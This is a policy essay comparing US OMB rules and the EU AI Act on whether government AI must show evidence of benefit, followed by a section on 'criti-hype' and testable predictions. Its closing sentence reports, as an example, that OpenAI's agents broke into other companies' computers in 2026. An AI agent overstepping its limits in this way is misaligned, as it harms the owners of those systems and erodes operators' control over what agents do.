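The American government has applied something like a proof-of-benefit rule to its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued binding instructions under President Biden in March 2024 and replaced them under President Trump in April 2025. Both versions cover only agencies' own systems, including those they buy, so neither applies to school districts or to companies selling AI to the public. Their main safeguards apply only to uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

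In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB told agencies to write down the expected benefit of each such use and support it with numbers they could check after launch, such as shorter waiting times or fewer deaths. If numbers weren't feasible, they could give a qualitative analysis, which also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Agencies then had to test the system in realistic conditions. They were not supposed to use it if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, or if the tests did not show that the system would achieve those benefits.

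That is close to a social hypothesis with a consequence attached. But it had a gap because, read literally, it required only agencies without numbers to make a comparison with alternatives, so an agency that could show shorter waiting times did not have to ask whether more staff would have shortened them further.

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), partly closes this gap. Agencies must now assess the expected benefit of any "high-impact" use "as compared to existing agency processes", whether or not they have quantitative data. They must also summarise the costs and expected savings, and consider the effects of not using AI. Comparing AI with current practice is a weaker test than comparing it with the best alternative use of the money, but it is much better than making no comparison.

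The 2025 rules require agencies to answer a better question about benefit, but the answer has less effect on whether they can use a system. OMB left out the instructions not to use a system whose benefits fail to outweigh its risks or don't appear in tests. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI if they skip the required steps or can't properly reduce its risks. But an agency could apparently predict a benefit, find little evidence of it in testing, have an official sign to accept the risk, and go ahead.

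OMB may not have intended this change. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found strong continuity between the two documents and counted about 14,700 words in the first and 9,700 in the second. They say it is often hard to tell whether a cut reflects a new policy or a wish to shorten the text. Friedler helped write the earlier instructions, so she has some stake in their survival, but anyone can compare the texts. In *Who Governs Government AI*, Langevin (2026) describes the change as a move from a precautionary approach to one that weighs benefits against risks. Her comparison table is misleading because it lists expected benefit only under the 2025 rules, when the 2024 rules also required it and were stricter about what followed.

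The 2025 rules also exempt a pilot project from the minimum safeguards if it is small, short and approved by the agency's chief AI officer. Where possible, participants must be able to opt out. The exemption is sensible if agencies use pilots to learn, since demanding full evidence before a small trial would prevent anyone from collecting it. But OMB doesn't require exempt pilots to have a comparison group, so an agency can finish one without learning whether the system helped.

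### How agencies avoid the requirement

Most federal AI never reaches the benefit assessment. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies labelled only 12% of the uses on the government's 2025 list as high-impact. Another 3% (110 uses) belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not. Many explained that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a phrase from OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Friedler told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

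Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the safeguards for high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed systems and moved four others out of active use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended anything below standard. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which removed the requirement. Several large departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had published no update.

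The 2025 rules were still in force in August 2026, when the government's personnel office told agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that these uses include software that evaluates individual applicants. The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. That may be right when the official reads every application. But an official with 300 applications and an AI-written summary of each may never look closely at the applicants the software described as weak.

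The office's chief information officer also wrote that adding AI to human judgement "leads to better outcomes". That may be true, but an agency would find out through a pre-launch test, and the new advice is that agencies usually don't need one. This official advice rests on a presumption that AI is beneficial. It doesn't forbid testing, and some agencies may well have been too cautious about harmless uses, such as drafting job announcements, but evaluating applicants isn't one of those harmless uses.

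The public can't easily check whether government AI delivered the benefits agencies expected. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB asks agencies to describe, in their own words, the problem each AI use is meant to solve and the benefits they expect. For deployed high-impact systems, it also asks whether they have done a test and an impact assessment. OMB never asks what benefit they measured. Adding a question about last year's expected benefit and this year's result would take little work, and it would be the most useful question on the form.

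### The European Union's rules on risk

The European Union's AI Act covers far more than the American instructions, because it applies to companies that sell AI as well as to governments that use it. But it is built around risk, banning some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and placing duties on "high-risk" ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists the main duties for providers of high-risk systems: managing risks, controlling the quality of their data, documenting the system, allowing for human oversight and monitoring performance after the sale.

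The Act does not generally require makers to show that their systems benefit anyone. Its preamble says that AI brings a wide range of economic, environmental and social benefits, and its articles deal with the dangers. An AI reading tutor that assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their lessons would probably count as high-risk. Its maker would have to show that the tutor is accurate enough for its purpose, but not that children who use it learn to read better. Medical AI is an exception, because separate European law on medical devices requires clinical evidence.

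This design makes sense for private buyers. A company that buys useless software with its own money bears most of the loss and can stop paying. Governments have a much stronger reason to step in when a product hurts other people. That reasoning doesn't cover public bodies, which spend taxpayers' money and make decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. The EU could reasonably leave the Act as it is for private buyers and ask its public authorities for evidence of benefit.

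The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay covers stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Other parts of the Act already apply, and it is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

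Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay bought time without fixing this. Requiring proof of benefit for every product would strengthen that complaint. Limiting the requirement to large public purchases would cost less, and the evidence could help every other authority considering the same product.

### Should critics have to prove harm?

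In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Doctorow is referring to the inflated claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds accepts that claim but presents it as a danger.

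Critics, like promoters, should have to state their predictions precisely enough to test. "AI tutors will destroy the love of reading" is as hard to refute as "AI tutors will transform education". A testable version of the first claim is that children who use the tutor daily will choose to read less at home by June than similar children who don't. A district could measure this in the trial it runs to see whether the tutor works.

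Exaggerated warnings can be as expensive as exaggerated promises. In the launch-or-test example, an agency that wrongly felt certain of a benefit would lose an average of $40 million compared with testing by launching the system right away, and one that wrongly felt certain of harm would lose $52 million by dropping it.

Both sides should meet the same standard of clarity, but the amount of evidence needed before acting can differ. In the example, a 40% chance of harm was enough to justify the test without proof of the harm. Critics also often lack access to the evidence. The vendor has the usage records and decides who may study the software, so it can usually test a predicted harm more easily than a parent can. A fair rule would require the critic to specify the harm and the vendor to supply the data.

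Vinsel has since also complained, as Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* recounts, that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology too often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of things that hurt people now. This is a fair criticism of someone who writes about robot teachers while schools are using faulty attendance software. It applies less to chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people now use. It also conflicts with Collingridge's point, because if researchers wait until a technology is hurting people to study it, it will already be hard to change.

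Calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is false. A critic who repeats a company's forecast adds no evidence for it, but the forecast may still be right. In 2021, a warning that AI agents would break into other companies' computers would have sounded like criti-hype, but OpenAI's agents did so in 2026.
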